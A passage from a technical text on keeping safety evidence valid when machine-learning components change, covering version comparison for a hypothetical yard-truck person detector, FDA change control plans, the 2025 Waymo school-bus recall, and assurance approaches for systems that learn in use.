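Five of the six were in daylight, where the new version found only one person the old one had missed. If the two versions were equally good by day, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 11% of the time, so the engineers can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is worse. They should look at the five recordings. If, for example, four of the five people were carrying ladders, the testers should stage more encounters with ladders before release.

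Comparing versions can also save labelling. The new version can miss a person only if the old version missed them too or the case is a negative flip, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + rate of negative flips

Engineers can run both versions on months of unlabelled recordings and have people check only the disagreements. If 10,000 independent encounters contain no negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), the rate of such flips is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule. This helps by day, when the old version had a good record, but doesn't help much at night, when the old version's miss rate is far too high.

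### Working out which evidence survives

Change-impact analysis is a systematic way to choose which tests to repeat after a change. Repeating all of them every time would be too expensive, and repeating only those that seem relevant is risky. Engineers list exactly what changed, follow the trace links to every requirement, test and assumption that depends on it, and record why each remaining piece of evidence still applies. An independent reviewer then challenges those reasons.

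| Change to the yard truck | Evidence that should survive | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Hazard analysis, brake tests, scanner's measured range | Miss rates, calibration, limits for monitors that use the network's internal values, share of the detector's misses that the scanner catches |
| New camera, same weights | Hazard analysis, brake tests | All the tests listed above, plus processing delay and the twin's camera model |
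| New type of brake pad | Detector's miss rates | Stopping distance, the twin's brake model, the distance at which the fallback takes over |
| Night shift | Miss rate in each condition, brake tests | Overall miss rate, rate of encounters |

Retraining the detector can change the scanner's figure in the failure budget, which is easy to overlook because the scanner itself hasn't changed. The figure is the share of the detector's misses that the scanner catches, and a retrained detector misses different people. If the new misses are mostly people in dark coats, the scanner may catch a smaller share of them.

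Trace links help narrow retesting at the boundaries between components, but not inside a neural network, because any weight may affect any output. They also include only the dependencies that somebody recorded. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, model parameters, configuration or surroundings can have very large effects, and call for new methods of managing change.

### Approving some updates in advance

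If every retraining needed a new approval, a medical device maker might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the work. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for an update that follows it. An update outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

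The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The table illustrates them with an invented plan that treats the yard truck as if it were a medical device.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Yard truck |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker may make | Retrain the same network on more night recordings; no new camera, higher speed or operation in snow |
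| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, evaluate and release the update | New test data for each update, a miss-rate limit for each condition, release to five trucks first |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better detection at night, possible negative flips by day |

The FDA also expects the device to keep its intended use. A plan can cover automatic updates, but the maker has to describe and justify them in the same way.

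The regulator is approving a test procedure, and repeated attempts make a bad version more likely to pass, as with the gates between test stages. A plan that allows each update to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before could also let accuracy fall by five points over ten updates. The protocol should therefore compare each update with a fixed minimum as well as with its predecessor.

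Past authorisations show that the FDA can administer this route. In February 2020, before the law changed, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind. Public summaries of later devices also mention such plans. But makers don't file a new application for an update that follows the plan, so the number of authorised plans doesn't show how many updates makers have released or rejected, or whether patients benefited.

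### The Waymo school-bus recall

American road vehicles have no comparable federal step before a software release. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, released new driving software in August 2025 that caused some cars to pass stopped school buses illegally. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of how this happened.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. This sometimes caused the software to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The report doesn't say whether Waymo had retrained a model or changed the method otherwise. Either way, a change to one function had triggered unwanted behaviour in an older one. To catch this, a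 change-impact analysis would have had to cover every function that used the predictions, and a regression test would have had to keep the bus stopped long enough for the car to drive on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release of the affected software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely |
| 22 September | First known event, found through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
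| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix outside its normal releases |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the behaviour.

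Outsiders also supplied much of the evidence. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras recorded violations. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 of them when she asked Waymo whether it had a fix, planned a recall or would stop driving near schools at busy times.

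Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations and declined to suspend service around schools. But violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the Austin district had counted a total of 24 by mid-January 2026. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, put the total at 23 later that month.

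One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

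The November fix could have passed its test in every case and still not prevented this violation, because the remote assistant was also part of the system. The evidence needs to show that the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals, whatever might make it move. Removing one cause of movement supports that claim but doesn't establish it.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to identify what caused them. More reports after the fix don't necessarily mean a higher violation rate, since the vehicles may have encountered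 more school buses and more people were watching for violations.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. To judge this record, an assessor would need to know how many encounters there were. Blad quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Ten school weeks at 2,000 encounters a week would give 20,000 encounters, and no violations in that many would put the violation rate below about 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if every violation leads to a citation, which requires a working camera and police action. Months when schools were closed would add little evidence.

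Waymo responded to two other problems by restricting where and when its cars could drive. According to NHTSA, it kept them off freeways while it investigated the causes of errors around construction zones. NHTSA also records that Waymo tightened weather limits and updated maps because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and that it did this while developing a permanent remedy. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during school pick-up and drop-off times. This was the more cautious choice while nobody knew why violations were continuing, and the restriction would have been narrow and easy to enforce. Waymo could argue, however, that it would put more human drivers near buses, and that they break the law too.

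### Systems that learn in use

Waymo could at least identify the affected software and replace it in every car. If each car had learned separately, Waymo might have had to investigate 3,067 versions.

Online learning also prevents the yard trucks from pooling their evidence. The fleet can test the detector's 1-in-1,000 limit in nine months only if all 100 trucks run the same frozen version. If each truck learns separately, each needs its own 2,995 encounters, which would take 75 years, and its detector would keep changing during that time. The trucks also have no reliable labels to learn from. If a truck trains on its own outputs as if they were correct, a person it misses is labelled as empty ground, which may make the next such person even harder to detect.

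This is why the draft aviation standard ED-324 / ARP6983 excludes models that adapt during use, and why EASA and the FAA are starting with frozen ones. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, reports that the FAA's roadmap calls for extra oversight of adaptive systems through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation in service. The study also finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

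**Bounded adaptation** limits what can change. Suppose the truck's network is frozen, but the truck may adjust the confidence needed to report a person, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising this cut-off can only remove reports, so the miss rate is highest at 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is highest at 0.3. Testing those two settings therefore covers the whole range. This fails if the truck may change each of a million weights by 1%, because nobody knows which combination is worst.

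Online calibration is the best-developed example. The National Academies say that simple calibration methods can adjust their one or two settings during use if the true answers are available, as they are for predicted paths, but describe calibration of more complex outputs as ad hoc. They also suggest mixing several models or switching between them. If every model were frozen, the system could adapt while each model could still be tested. This is a research direction, and the switching rule would need its own evidence.

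**A frozen fallback** keeps an approved version available. For the truck, the simplest arrangement is to run the learning detector beside the frozen one and brake if either detects a person. The pair can't miss more people than the frozen detector would alone, however badly the learning detector performs. But the learning detector could cause many needless stops, so the truck would need a limit on false alarms, after which it would ignore that detector. The arrangement also doesn't protect against a change in the yard that affects the frozen detector, such as the night shift.

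The fallbacks described earlier for mobile robots and the F-16 are encouraging for control, but engineers could define the dangerous states there by position and motion. Neither demonstration tested a camera-based detector that kept learning, where the main danger is that every component misses a person.

**Assurance cases updated from operational data** connect claims to live measurements. For the truck, a counter would track the share of encounters that happen at night, which the case assumes is at most 7.9%. If the share exceeded that limit, the case would mark the overall miss-rate claim as unsupported and the operator would have to act. Zheng and colleagues similarly want engineers to version the specifications of learned components and revise them along with the model, its training data, the operating domain and the evidence from use.

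Parts of this already work in limited experiments. Herd and colleagues made separate failure estimates for each situation, for example, but used stored photographs with known answers. The complete approach is much less developed. Zheng and colleagues list certification across the lifecycle as a research challenge, and the framework in *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* is conceptual and draws on standards, literature and expert interviews. The National Academies found little in research, standards or engineering practice about evaluating learned components during operation.

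Automatic updates are also safer when they add restrictions than when they remove them. A week of data can show that the yard has too many night encounters, so software could reasonably slow the trucks or stop night work at once. The same week contains only about 77 encounters, far too few to justify faster driving or a wider domain. Software that raised its confidence estimate after every quiet week could repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod. An operator could automatically apply restrictions based on the updated case, but an independent assessor should approve their removal.
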